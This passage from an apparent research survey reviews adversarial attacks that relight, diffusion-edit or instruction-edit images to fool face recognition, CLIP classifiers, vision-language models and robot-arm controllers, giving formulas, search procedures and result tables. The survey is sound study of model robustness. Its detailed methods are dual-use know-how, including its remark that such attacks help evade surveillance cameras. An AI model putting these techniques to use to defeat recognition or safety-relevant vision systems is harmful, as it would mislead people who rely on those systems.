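Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether people could match the relit faces, but their results with random lighting offer some indirect evidence. At $\varepsilon=0.4$, random lighting lowered FaceNet's AUC by only 0.004, so changes within that limit usually leave enough of the face visible, though the optimized lighting may be among the exceptions. At 0.8, random lighting alone lowered the AUC by 0.046, and an automated quality score also worsened noticeably. The strongest results in the table are therefore the most likely to include faces that people couldn't identify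 either.

How much this matters depends on the use. Somebody evading a surveillance camera benefits from a dark picture as much as from a deceptive one, but a passport gate could reject the dark picture and take another.

AIR tries to avoid the problem by fixing the two coefficients that it treats as controlling overall brightness. It also penalises each of the other seven for leaving the range that is usual in ordinary portraits:

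$$p(L_i)=1-e^{-\frac12\left(\frac{L_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that coefficient in the relighting model's training data. A value two standard deviations from the mean costs 0.86 if it falls outside the range. Making this penalty ten times heavier reduced the combined attack's success on MegaGAN from 79.6% to 66.5%, so much of it didn't depend on extreme light.

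In a study with 72 people, 34.5% of the ratings for AIR's pictures were 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of visible artefacts, compared with 7.4% for untouched photographs. AIR's pictures also contained pixel noise, and the participants judged artefacts rather than identity.

### Relighting objects and scenes

An object's correct label rarely depends on the lighting. Liu and colleagues had already attacked classifiers in 2018 by changing the light on 3D models, using 49 spherical-harmonic coefficients for each of three colours. One of their lighting settings caused a classifier to label a T-shirt as a miniskirt. When they restricted the light to a sky model with three parameters, adversarial settings still existed but were harder to find. *RenderBender* (2024), a survey of attacks that use 3D rendering, lists only one other attack that manipulates a scene's light.

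Liu and colleagues also tested whether training on such images helps. They added 100 rendered images to a classifier's training set, then tested the classifier on 500 real photographs of oranges under projected light. Using only oranges made the test narrow, but the labels were indisputable. Accuracy was 4.6% without the extra images, 40.4% with randomly lit ones and 65.8% with adversarially lit ones.

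Recent attacks relight ordinary photographs with IC-Light, a diffusion model that redraws a picture to fit a given pattern of light. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, used it in the Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA). ITA places three soft spots of light over the image, each with a position $c_i$, an intensity $I_i$ and a radius $r_i$:

$$F(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{3}I_i\exp\left(-\frac{\|z-c_i\|^2}{2r_i^2}\right)$$

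That makes 12 numbers in all. IC-Light then relights the photograph to match $F$. The attack looks for the spots that minimise

$$\log p(y\mid x')+0.1\,L_{\text{percep}}+0.01\,L_{\text{dist}}$$

where $p(y\mid x')$ is the target model's confidence in the correct label. $L_{\text{percep}}$ penalises visible differences from the original, mainly to prevent over- and underexposure, and $L_{\text{dist}}$ keeps the spots apart. (The published formula has the opposite sign on the confidence term, which would help the model. This is probably a misprint.)

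ITA uses an evolutionary search, which needs no gradients from the diffusion model. In each round, it draws 20 settings from a bell-shaped distribution, relights the photograph with each, and shifts the distribution towards those that worked best. With 200 rounds, one photograph can take 4,000 relightings.

The targets were four versions of CLIP, which classify a picture by finding the label whose text embedding is closest to the picture's. The test used 80 possible labels and 300 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The table gives the models' accuracy.

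| Light | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Random spots | 71% | 81% | 93% | 67% |
| Optimized spots | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |

Random spots account for between a third and nearly two thirds of each drop. Some of that may come from IC-Light redrawing details of the object, since the test did not include photographs put through IC-Light with their lighting unchanged. On a four-point scale for naturalness, GPT-4o rated the originals 3.65 and the optimized pictures about 2.1 to 2.2. No people checked whether the objects were still recognisable.

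The errors carried over to models that answer questions about pictures. LLaVA-1.5 answered 68% of questions correctly on the original photographs, 59% under random spots and 48% under spots optimized against CLIP.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Light as Deception*, found that IC-Light's usual modes, which follow a text or a background picture, also change the contents of the background. Their attack therefore gives IC-Light a plain gradient between two colours, which GPT-4o initially chooses to suit the scene. They tested the attack on the captioning model BLIP-2 using CIDEr, which scores a model's captions by their overlap with captions that people wrote. Optimizing only the colours and their balance lowered the score from 1.33 to 1.14. Optimizing every pixel of the light pattern lowered it to 0.87, and doing both lowered it to 0.81. Optimizing every pixel more than doubled the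 drop in score, but a lamp could not easily produce a light pattern with thousands of independent pixels.

What an attack's parameters can change in a picture matters more than how many there are. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds a half-transparent coloured triangle, using nine parameters to ITA's 12. On the same 300 photographs, it reduced the four CLIP models' accuracy to between 11% and 36%. The attack can also work in a room, using a torch, a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cutout. But the digital version lays a flat colour over the picture without following the surfaces beneath, so it looks more like a translucent sticker than a change of light. Larger triangles were more effective still, but looked like something blocking the view.

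Lighting attacks also work on systems that navigate or control robots. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025) describes one that switches indoor lights on and off to mislead navigation agents. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) optimized the colour, brightness, height and beam angle of one spotlight against models that control a robot arm. In simulation, the model SmolVLA completed 81.2% of tasks in one test suite under ordinary light. Random spotlights alone reduced this to 15.4%, and the optimized spotlight reduced it to zero.

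Training on pictures with randomly altered colours brought success under the optimized spotlight back to 78.8%, but the model had learned to ignore colour. When a real arm had to pick a red or a blue ball on command, its success rate under normal light was at most 48.8% with this training, compared with 78.8% without it. Watanabe and colleagues then varied brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness, but not hue, and the arm succeeded in 95.0% of trials under normal light and 88.8% under the adversarial lamp. A strongly coloured lamp could in principle make the two balls look alike to anyone, but this one evidently left enough colour to tell them apart.

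## Moving the edit into diffusion models (2023–2026)

ITA passes photographs through a diffusion model but searches only over the light pattern the model is given. From 2023, other attacks changed the diffusion process itself by altering the starting noisy image, the denoising steps or the features inside the network. Their images usually score higher for realism than those from GAN attacks, but few of these attacks edit a nameable attribute.

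### Turning a photograph into noise and back

The usual way to invert a photograph in a diffusion model is DDIM inversion, which takes its name from a sampler (denoising diffusion implicit models) that adds no fresh randomness, so the same noise always produces the same picture. At each step, the network predicts the noise $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$ in the current image $x_t$. The sampler uses this to estimate the finished picture, $P_t$, and then moves to a slightly less noisy image:

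$$P_t=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

Suppose $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, a pixel of $x_t$ is 0.90 and the network predicts its noise to be 0.50. The estimated value of the finished pixel is then $(0.90-0.6\times0.50)/0.8=0.75$. If $\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ is 0.81, the pixel's next value is $0.9\times0.75+0.436\times0.50$, or about 0.89.

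Inversion applies the same rule in reverse, from the photograph towards noise. The result is approximate because each step needs the network's prediction for the next image, which doesn't exist yet, and uses the prediction for the current image instead. Small steps keep this error small. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024) state in *SCA* that earlier attacks needed up to about 1,000 steps for an accurate inversion.

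The depth of inversion matters only if the attacker changes the noisy image; otherwise, denoising returns roughly the original photograph. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$, the noisy image is still mostly photograph (weighted 0.95, against 0.32 for the noise), and the few remaining steps can alter only texture and small details. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$, the weights are 0.10 and 0.995, and the model determines the layout again as it denoises. Rerunning more steps therefore gives the attacker more freedom but makes the result less faithful to the original. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) changes the image at low noise levels for this reason.

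### What a gradient costs

Sending a gradient back through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, because backpropagation normally stores each step's intermediate results until the gradient reaches that step. If each step produced 3 GB of intermediate results, 40 steps would produce 120 GB, which is more than the 48 GB on an NVIDIA A40, a common research card.

Segment-wise backpropagation reduces the memory needed to compute an exact gradient through the denoising process. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of diffusion-based attacks, describes how one group used it to attack classifiers protected by diffusion purification. The program divides the denoising into segments and stores only the noisy image at the start of each. When the gradient reaches a segment, the program repeats that part of the denoising to recompute the intermediate results.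 Most attacks that edit photographs use shortcuts that need less computation, and the choice of shortcut affects what they can change.

### Adjusting the noise, the model or part of a face

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, invert a face and then adjust the starting noise, the weights of the diffusion model, or both. They minimise

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')-\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

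LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people. KL measures how far the classifier's probabilities have moved from those for the original photograph. Wang and colleagues optimize over only 15 denoising steps so that the gradient fits in memory. They then produce the final picture with 40 steps and check that it still fools the classifier.

The noise here has as many values as the image, 196,608 for a 256 × 256 color image, so this search can change as many values as a pixel attack can. Only the denoising and the LPIPS penalty keep the results looking like faces.

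The attack targeted a classifier that identified 307 celebrities with 89% accuracy. One version used gradients from this classifier, while another, which Wang and colleagues call black-box, used gradients from a network trained on ImageNet. The table covers 500 photographs and includes Joshi and colleagues' attack, which used AttGAN's age control.

| What the attack changes | Source of gradients | Success | FID | Seconds per picture |
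|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unedited photographs) | – | – | 30.67 | – |
| AttGAN's age control | target | 71.8% | 48.92 | 50 |
| Starting noise | target | 100% | 37.93 | 37 |
| Diffusion model | target | 99.2% | 36.61 | 31 |
| Both | target | 99.4% | 36.66 | 31 |
| Starting noise | ImageNet network | 59.2% | 114.99 | 206 |
| Diffusion model | ImageNet network | 100% | 96.88 | 67 |
| Both | ImageNet network | 100% | 94.36 | 65 |

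With access to the target's gradients, the attack succeeded almost every time, and its best FID of 36.61 was close to the 30.67 of unedited photographs. The changes were small and usually confined to one part of the face. But this target was easy to fool. It was trained on only about 14 photographs of each celebrity, and a Gaussian blur alone lowered its accuracy on the unedited pictures from 100% to 52.2%.

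The black-box results are weaker than the 100% figure suggests. An ImageNet network has learned nothing about identity, so its gradients change the face in ways unrelated to who the person is. The program checks the target's output after each round and continues until that output is wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting faces look unrealistic and unlike the originals. If people couldn't recognise the person either, the classifier's failure is weak evidence of poor robustness.

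Their other method needs no gradients through the diffusion model. It inverts the photograph and a picture of somebody else, then copies part of the other person's noise:

$$\hat x_T=(1-m)\odot x_T^{\text{source}}+m\odot x_T^{\text{other}}$$

The mask $m$ selects the areas that most affect the classifier's prediction, and the program resizes the mask until that prediction changes. The procedure as printed would start by copying the whole other picture, but the experiments can't have run that way, since the attack took about 15 tries on average. The attack succeeded on 98.8% to 99.8% of photographs in 19 to 27 seconds each, with an FID of 64 to 67.

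Wang and colleagues note that the copied areas are usually the nose, eyes, chin and forehead. A face with another person's eyes and nose may no longer show the original person, yet any new answer from the model counts as a successful attack. Nobody compared the faces before and after the edit, so some of these answers may have been correct.

### Keeping the content of the picture

The Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), also from 2023, searches over the noise from a full inversion in Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. It avoids storing the denoising steps by replacing their combined derivative with a constant. Holding the predicted noise fixed in the formula for $P_t$ gives

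$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_T}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}}$$

which is about 14.6 for Stable Diffusion. The attack computes the gradient for the finished picture and multiplies it by this number. That amounts to assuming that a change to the noise at one position shows up at the same position in the picture. Real denoising can also turn it into a change somewhere else, and the approximate gradient can't anticipate that.

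Alotaibi and Ahmed report that ACA's success rates on ImageNet classifiers were 13% to 50% higher than those of earlier unrestricted attacks. However, Pan and colleagues show that ACA's edits can lose much of an image's content. In one of their examples, a woman sitting in a sled next to a standing man is missing from ACA's version. They argue that limiting the change to the noise can't prevent this, because a small change to the noise can produce a large change in the image. ACA's high transfer rates are therefore hard to interpret, since an edit that removes the labelled object would count as a successful transfer to every competent classifier.

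Their own attack, SCA, uses an inversion that ties the result more closely to the photograph. Instead of following one path into noise, it mixes the photograph with independent random noise at every level. It then works out what the sampler would have to add at each step to get from one of these images to the next:

$$z_t=\frac{x_{t-1}-\hat\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\hat\mu_t$ is the sampler's prediction for the next image and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of fresh noise it would normally add. Adding $\sigma_tz_t$ at each step reproduces the photograph exactly. The attack changes only $x_T$ and keeps every $z_t$ fixed, so each step adds back some information about the original. A language model that can read images also writes a detailed caption, which guides both the inversion and the denoising. A faster sampler reduces the process to 10 to 20 steps. SCA is on average 12 times faster than earlier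 attacks, with comparable success.

In one example, SCA alters the writing on a coffee cup and the pattern on the coffee while the rest of the scene stays much the same. Such an edit is more likely to preserve the label than one that removes a person, but the optimization still determines what changes, without any instruction to alter the writing.

*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) introduced DiffAttack, which uses the diffusion model's attention maps to preserve the image's structure. A cross-attention map shows which parts of the image respond to a word in the caption, such as "dog". Self-attention maps show how strongly each part of the image draws on the others, and so capture its layout. DiffAttack changes the inverted image to fool a classifier, while keeping the self-attention maps close to the originals and diverting the cross-attention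 maps. It inverts the image only partway, so it has fewer steps to store. The attention maps need no extra memory because the model already computes them.

The paper calls this an implicit ensemble attack, because it misleads the classifier and also disrupts how the diffusion model matches words to image regions. This helps the attack transfer to other models, but a diffusion model that no longer connects the word "dog" with the dog can't help confirm that the picture still shows one.

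ACA and DiffAttack both failed Fazlija and colleagues' test of realism, although the researchers had expected diffusion attacks to look more natural than attacks that change colours. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) attributes the loss of content in diffusion attacks to the sensitivity of the latent space. It treats visual consistency and attack strength as conflicting aims and handles them in separate stages.

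### Steering each denoising step

*AdvDiff* (2023) leaves the model and its features alone and adds the target classifier's gradient while the picture forms. Dai, Liang and Xiao, in *Supplementary Materials for AdvDiff*, derive this from Bayes' rule. For a wanted wrong answer $y_a$,

$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y_a)=\nabla_x\log p(x)+\nabla_x\log p(y_a\mid x)$$

The first term on the right comes from the diffusion model, conditioned on the true class, and the second comes from the target classifier. Each denoising step therefore moves the image towards a realistic picture of the true class, such as a dog, and towards one that the classifier labels as something else, such as a cat. AdvDiff also adjusts the starting noise between runs.

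The gradient passes through the classifier but not through the denoising steps, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) distinguishes attacks that alter the image during denoising, such as AdvDiff and the related VENOM, from those that backpropagate through all the steps, such as SD-NAE.

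AdvDiff's guidance uses almost the same formula as classifier guidance, in which a classifier's gradient makes an image generator produce a picture of a chosen class. But AdvDiff usually doesn't turn the dog into a real cat, apparently because the target classifier's gradients mostly add faint patterns. *SemDiff* describes AdvDiff's pictures as having visible perturbations and almost no change in content. According to *SemDiff*, this happens because diffusion models settle the overall content early, when the image is too noisy for the classifier to give a useful gradient, so most of AdvDiff's changes come late and affect only details.

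AdvDiff also starts from random noise rather than from a photograph, so its results have no original to be faithful to.

### Named attributes in h-space

Of the 18 attacks on image models in Alotaibi and Ahmed's survey, SemDiff is the most similar to the earlier attribute attacks on GANs, because it optimizes the strengths of several named attributes together. It does so in h-space, the deepest layer of the denoising network. The network shrinks the noisy image to a small grid of features, $h_t$, and then enlarges it again. These features describe the picture's content with little spatial detail.

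For each attribute $i$, SemDiff trains a small network $F_i$ that takes $h_t$ and returns the change that would add the attribute. The attack adds these changes with adjustable weights:

$$\Delta h_t=\sum_i w_{i,t}\,F_i(h_t,t)$$

A weight of zero leaves the attribute unchanged, and a negative weight reverses it, so a negative weight on "smiling" makes the face more serious. The edit changes only $P_t$, the term in the sampler's formula that estimates the finished picture. The sampler still computes the noise it adds back from the unedited features, because changing both terms would largely cancel the edit.

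Training uses 1,000 inverted pictures and a pair of phrases, such as "face" and "smiling face". Each $F_i$ learns to minimise

$$L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_{\text{rec}}\|P-P_{\text{src}}\|+\lambda_{\text{adv}}L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(P),y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

where $P_{\text{src}}$ is the estimate without the edit. $L_{\text{CLIP}}$ falls as the change in the picture matches the change in the text, much as in CLIP2Protect. $L_{\text{CE}}$ falls as the target model becomes more confident in the attacker's chosen answer. The direction for "smiling" therefore learns to add a smile and also to fool this particular classifier.

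To attack an image, SemDiff keeps these networks fixed and adjusts the weights to minimise

$$L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(P_t),y_{\text{target}}\big)+\lambda_1L_{\text{CE}}\big(g(P_t),y_{\text{source}}\big)+\lambda_2\sum_i|w_{i,t}|$$

The auxiliary classifier $g$ should still predict the original label, as in Song and colleagues' attack. The last term keeps the edits small. SemDiff edits only the early steps, when the content forms. It then denoises normally and adds a little noise near the end to improve quality.

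It handles the memory problem by computing each gradient from the current estimate $P_t$, which takes one pass through the denoising network. $P_t$ is recognisable even when $x_t$ is still mostly noise. Using $x_t$ for the gradient instead lowered the success rate on faces from 100% to 65.7%.

The main experiment generated women's faces and used the attributes smiling, young, tanned, strong jawline and bushy eyebrows to try to make a classifier label them male. SemDiff and AdvDiff both succeeded on all 1,000 faces, and SemDiff's FID was only slightly better (27.6 against 28.8). The more informative test compared directions trained to fool the classifier with directions trained without the adversarial loss. The weight in the table is the average edit strength in successful attacks.

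| Attributes | Success, ordinary directions | Weight | Success, adversarial directions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 76.6% | 0.41 | 100% | 0.17 |
| Smiling | 90.6% | 1.29 | 100% | 0.43 |
| Bushy eyebrows | 69.3% | 1.44 | 99.9% | 0.73 |
| Strong jawline | 45.6% | 1.27 | 99.2% | 0.50 |

The ordinary directions, which change only the named attributes, fooled the classifier quite often. All five attributes together were less effective than smiling alone, but the two searches differed. The single-attribute search kept increasing the weight until the classifier failed, whereas the joint search penalised large weights. Pushing the smile that far also made the images less realistic, with an FID of 40.9 against 28.9 for the adversarial version.

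Training the attribute directions adversarially raised the success rate to nearly 100% with much smaller edits. So, as with SemanticAdv, a pattern hidden in the attribute edit helps fool the classifier. SemDiff builds this pattern into the attribute direction beforehand, whereas SemanticAdv adds a new one for each face.

Removing a woman's smile is the most convincing case of a genuine classifier error, because people would still see a woman. SemDiff suggests that men in the photographs may smile less than women, which would lead the classifier to treat a serious face as a sign of a man. A stronger jaw and bushier eyebrows are less convincing cases, because they may make the face look like a man's to people too.

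The same problem is more obvious in an experiment that made a classifier of animal faces label dogs as cats. Three of the four attributes used in the attack were a cat's fur, short snout and pointed ears. The attack succeeded on about 95% of the pictures, but a dog with all three features is at least partly a cat. The only safeguard is the auxiliary classifier, which was trained on the same data as the target. SemDiff measured realism automatically and had nobody check the labels.

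A third set of attributes, for ImageNet, consisted of sun, fog and several kinds of blur, which rarely change what an object is. With these, SemDiff fooled one classifier on 98.5% of pictures and another on 97.4%. After JPEG compression, it still fooled the first classifier 71.3% of the time, compared with 50.1% for AdvDiff. Compression can remove AdvDiff's fine perturbations but not effects such as fog.

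SemDiff starts from random noise, so these results don't show how well it preserves a real photograph. Its training already inverts photographs, and nothing in the method seems to prevent an attacker from starting with one. (Alotaibi and Ahmed list SemDiff as using a substitute model, but the results here rely on the target's own gradients.)

Most of the other attacks don't edit attributes, since their changes don't correspond to anything one could name. The same is true of *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), which skips the denoising steps. It optimizes the code that Stable Diffusion's encoder produces, and the decoder turns the result directly into a picture. This removes the memory problem and favours smooth changes over fine noise, but it also gives up the part of the model that could add a smile or fog on request.

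### Attacks on vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images are now common targets, but attackers seldom use a diffusion model's gradients against them. Of the ten papers on such targets that Alotaibi and Ahmed surveyed, only two did. Most of the others used the diffusion model only to generate images for an attack that was optimized outside that model.

AdvDiffVLM guides each denoising step with gradients from several CLIP models and relies on transfer to attack commercial systems. In *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) find that this guidance disturbs sampling so heavily that image quality suffers. Their method, CloakDiff, is meant to stop vision-language models from working out a person's age or location from a photograph posted online.

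CloakDiff combines ideas from AdvDiff and DiffAttack. At every denoising step it adds a gradient that moves the picture's CLIP embedding towards that of an unrelated image, pushes the cross-attention maps away from the original ones, and holds the self-attention maps in place. To reconstruct the photograph more exactly, it also adjusts the embedding of the empty caption, which the sampler uses alongside the real caption. Another network then hides the original photograph inside the protected version so that the owner can recover it. The edit is meant to be invisible, so it doesn't correspond to a nameable attribute, and friends should find the picture as useful as before.

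*REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) provides the broadest test of a diffusion attack on these models. It tests 13 vision-language models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1-Mini, on 832 questions about scenes such as traffic and robot arms. The attackers had no access to the models and got one try per question.

| Images shown to the models | Average share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 32.9% |
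| Blended with a picture of the wrong answer | 44.8% |
| AdvDiffVLM | 47.0% |
| AnyAttack (noise from a trained generator) | 49.9% |
| Chain-of-Attack (optimized pixel noise) | 54.6% |

The benchmark counts these wrong answers as attack successes, but the models would have got nearly a third of the questions wrong even without an attack. AdvDiffVLM raised the error rate by 14 percentage points, only about 2 more than visibly blending two pictures and less than optimized pixel noise did. It resisted defences better, however. Filtering out suspicious frequencies lowered the error rate under FOA-Attack, another pixel attack, from 48.1% to 42.4%, but under AdvDiffVLM only from 47.0% to 45.8%.

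## Edits steered by written instructions (2023–2026)

Most diffusion attacks no longer edited named attributes. SemDiff did, but it needed a separately trained network for each one. An editor that follows written instructions can attempt any change that can be described in words, such as "make it in snow", without new training. The edit may not preserve the label, even if the instruction doesn't mention the object's class. Carrying out the instruction can change the class, and an optimizer can also change things that the instruction doesn't mention.

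### How InstructPix2Pix balances image and text

An editor needs before-and-after pairs of pictures, each with a matching instruction, to learn to follow instructions. Few such pairs existed, so Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) generated them for *InstructPix2Pix*. They wrote 700 examples by hand, each with a caption, an instruction and a caption for the edited picture. They then fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these examples and used it to write more than 450,000 others. For a caption about a girl riding a horse, it might write the instruction "have her ride a dragon" and a matching caption.

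Stable Diffusion then turned each pair of captions into a pair of pictures. Two similar captions normally produce quite different pictures, so Brooks and colleagues reused attention maps from the first picture when they generated the second. They made 100 pairs of pictures for each pair of captions, filtered them with several CLIP tests, and kept up to four pairs in which the change between the pictures best matched the change between the captions.

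The finished editor starts from random noise and receives the encoded photograph and the instruction at every denoising step, so it needs no inversion. At each step it combines three predictions of the noise:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t)+s_I\big[\epsilon(z_t,x)-\epsilon(z_t)\big]+s_T\big[\epsilon(z_t,x,c)-\epsilon(z_t,x)\big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent code, $x$ the photograph and $c$ the instruction. The first bracket is how much the photograph changes the prediction, and the second is how much the instruction changes it further. Suppose the network predicts 0.10 with neither, 0.30 with the photograph alone, and 0.34 with both. With $s_I=1.5$ and $s_T=7.5$, the combined prediction is $0.10+1.5\times0.20+7.5\times0.04=0.70$.

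Raising $s_I$ keeps more of the photograph's structure, and raising $s_T$ makes the edit stronger. Brooks and colleagues usually got the best results with $s_I$ between 1 and 1.5 and $s_T$ between 5 and 10, but they adjusted both by hand for each picture. Neither weight guarantees that the rest of the photograph stays the same, and the editor sometimes changed too much or edited the wrong object. It also reproduced correlations between profession and gender when the instruction was to make people look like doctors or flight attendants. In an attack on a gender classifier, an instruction about clothes could therefore change the true label.

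### Instruct2Attack

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Instruct2Attack*, keep the editor and the instruction fixed and optimize where the two guidance terms apply:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t)+s_I\,\alpha\odot\big[\epsilon(z_t,x)-\epsilon(z_t)\big]+s_T\,\beta\odot\big[\epsilon(z_t,x,c)-\epsilon(z_t,x)\big]$$

The factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each hold a number between 0 and 1 for every entry of the latent code. The code has 32 by 32 positions with four entries at each, so the search varies 8,192 numbers across the two factors. All of them start at 1, which gives the ordinary edit. Because 1 is also the maximum, the attack can only weaken the guidance. Lowering $\alpha$ at an entry makes the edit follow the photograph less closely there, and lowering $\beta$ suppresses part of the requested change.

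The attack maximises

$$L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x'),y\big)-100\,\max\{0,\;\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')-0.3\}$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ rises as the classifier loses confidence in the correct label $y$. Each round generates the edited picture in 20 denoising steps, passes it to the classifier and moves every factor by 0.1. The search stops when the classifier errs on a picture within the LPIPS limit, or after 200 rounds. If the final picture exceeds the limit, the program sets $s_T$ to zero, raises $s_I$ until the picture is close enough to the photograph, and then restores as much of $s_T$ as the limit allows. A picture repaired in this way might barely show the requested change, but few seem to have needed it.

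The limit of 0.3 is loose. Ordinary edits had an average LPIPS distance of 0.29 from their originals, so the attack is allowed to change a picture about as much as the instruction itself would.

Four of the instructions were the same for every photograph: put it in snow, set it at night, make it a sketch, and make it a vintage photo. GPT-4 generated a fifth for each photograph from its class, a BLIP-2 caption, and 50 manually written examples, without access to the image itself. The model was also told not to change the object's category. For a panda, the generated instruction was to add bamboo in the background.

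The suggested edit for an image of a baby's crib was to add a teddy bear. ImageNet has classes for both cribs and teddy bears, so the attack would count as a success if a classifier labeled the edited image "teddy bear", even though the image would contain one.

The table shows classification accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The Instruct2Attack figures are averages over five instructions. AutoAttack is a standard set of pixel attacks, limited here to changes of 4 out of 255. LPA also adds noise to the pixels, but under the same LPIPS limit as Instruct2Attack. The two classifiers are ResNet-50 and the larger, newer Swin-L.

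| Classifier | Unedited | AutoAttack | LPA | Instruct2Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 64.0% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Swin-L, ordinary training | 85.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Swin-L, adversarial training | 78.9% | 59.6% | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| Swin-L, diffusion purification | 81.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% | 55.2% |

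Liu and colleagues stress that the accuracy of the adversarially trained Swin-L, then the strongest model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, fell from 59.6% to 5.0%. But LPA lowered the model's accuracy even further without editing anything that people could name. The fall therefore reflects how much change the LPIPS limit allows more than any special weakness to snow or night.

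Instruct2Attack has a clearer advantage against purification, which removes noise more easily than edits. In a smaller test on 200 photographs, where the attacks took purification into account, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 protected by purification fell to 9.0% under Instruct2Attack and 46.0% under LPA. Instruct2Attack also transferred better between adversarially trained networks, reducing their average accuracy to 39.9%, about 15 points lower than LPA did. Between ordinary networks, an older attack that slightly bends the image transferred a little better than Instruct2Attack.

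### How much the instruction matters

Liu and colleagues suggest that the classifiers failed because snowy and night-time scenes are rare in their training data. Their own experiment with snow, which used 500 photographs and classifiers with ordinary training, points to a different cause.

| Version of the photograph | ResNet-50 accuracy | Swin-L accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 77.4% | 82.4% |
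| Ordinary snow edit | 71.6% | 82.4% |
| Snow edit, text guidance optimized | 30.4% | 54.2% |
| Snow edit, image guidance optimized | 25.4% | 36.0% |
| Snow edit, both optimized | 2.0% | 8.8% |

Ordinary snow did not reduce Swin-L's accuracy. Optimizing the image guidance reduced accuracy more than optimizing the text guidance, although the image term doesn't depend on the instruction. The choice among the five instructions also made little difference. Averaged over all 22 combinations of model and defence, accuracy was between 15.4% and 17.6% for each instruction. As with SemanticAdv and CLIP2Protect, the named change mostly disguises another change that the optimizer adds.

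### Searching over embeddings

An attacker can also optimize the text. Stable Diffusion turns each word of a prompt into an embedding. SD-NAE, another attack from 2023, adjusts the embedding of the class word by gradient descent until the target model makes a mistake. The search starts at an ordinary word such as "cat" but can end at an embedding that matches no word, so the image may look odd in ways the prompt doesn't describe. SD-NAE generates new pictures instead of editing a photograph.

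### Searching over the words

Searching over whole words keeps the prompt readable, but there is no gradient from one word to the next. In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore used a genetic algorithm, which produces better prompts from earlier ones. Their attack generates images from text rather than editing an existing image. It needs no access to the generator's weights, so they could run it on the commercial service Midjourney.

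Each prompt names an animal, which stays fixed, and has slots for its number, colour, appearance and pose, and for the background, weather and viewing angle. The weather slot, for instance, has eight options, from "sunny" to "humid". The program starts with 20 random prompts and scores each one by

$$\text{share of its pictures misclassified}+0.1\times\text{CLIP similarity to the animal's name}$$

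High-scoring prompts are more likely to become parents, and a child takes the word for each slot from one of its two parents. Each word then has a 1% chance of changing at random. In every generation, the program also deletes two of the worst prompt's words from the vocabulary, which reduced the number of queries from 201 to 127. The search stops after eight generations.

Across pictures of ten kinds of animal, a ResNet-101 classifier misclassified 4.1% of those from plain prompts, 36.5% of those from prompts with random words, and 84.7% of those from the evolved prompts. Random words therefore caused many errors even without optimization.

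Zhu and colleagues then took 198 misclassified pictures made with the most successful prompts and counted the words in those prompts. "Foggy" appeared in 46.3% of cases and "humid" in 35.5%, together over 80% of the weather words. "Green" was the most common colour (61.0%), "stretching" the most common pose (53.3%) and "wearing clothes" the most common appearance (38.1%). These frequencies don't measure each word's separate effect. An ineffective word can spread because it shares a prompt with an effective one, and the program can delete an effective word early.

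A test on real photographs gives better evidence that the words describe a genuine weakness in the classifier. Zhu and colleagues searched Google for phrases such as "A horse in a foggy day" and classified 50 of the results. The classifier got 21 wrong (42%), compared with 7 (14%) for searches with random words. The sample is small, and search results can include pictures that don't clearly show the animal, but no generator or optimizer had altered these photographs.

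Ten volunteers rated how clearly the generated pictures showed the intended animal on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.1 with the CLIP term in the score and 3.3 without it, even though every prompt named the animal.

This improvement is surprisingly large given the CLIP term's small weight. With eight pictures per prompt, one more misclassified picture adds 0.125 to the score. CLIP similarities between pictures and short captions usually vary by at most 0.2, which changes the score by at most 0.02. The term can therefore do little more than choose between prompts with the same number of misclassified pictures.

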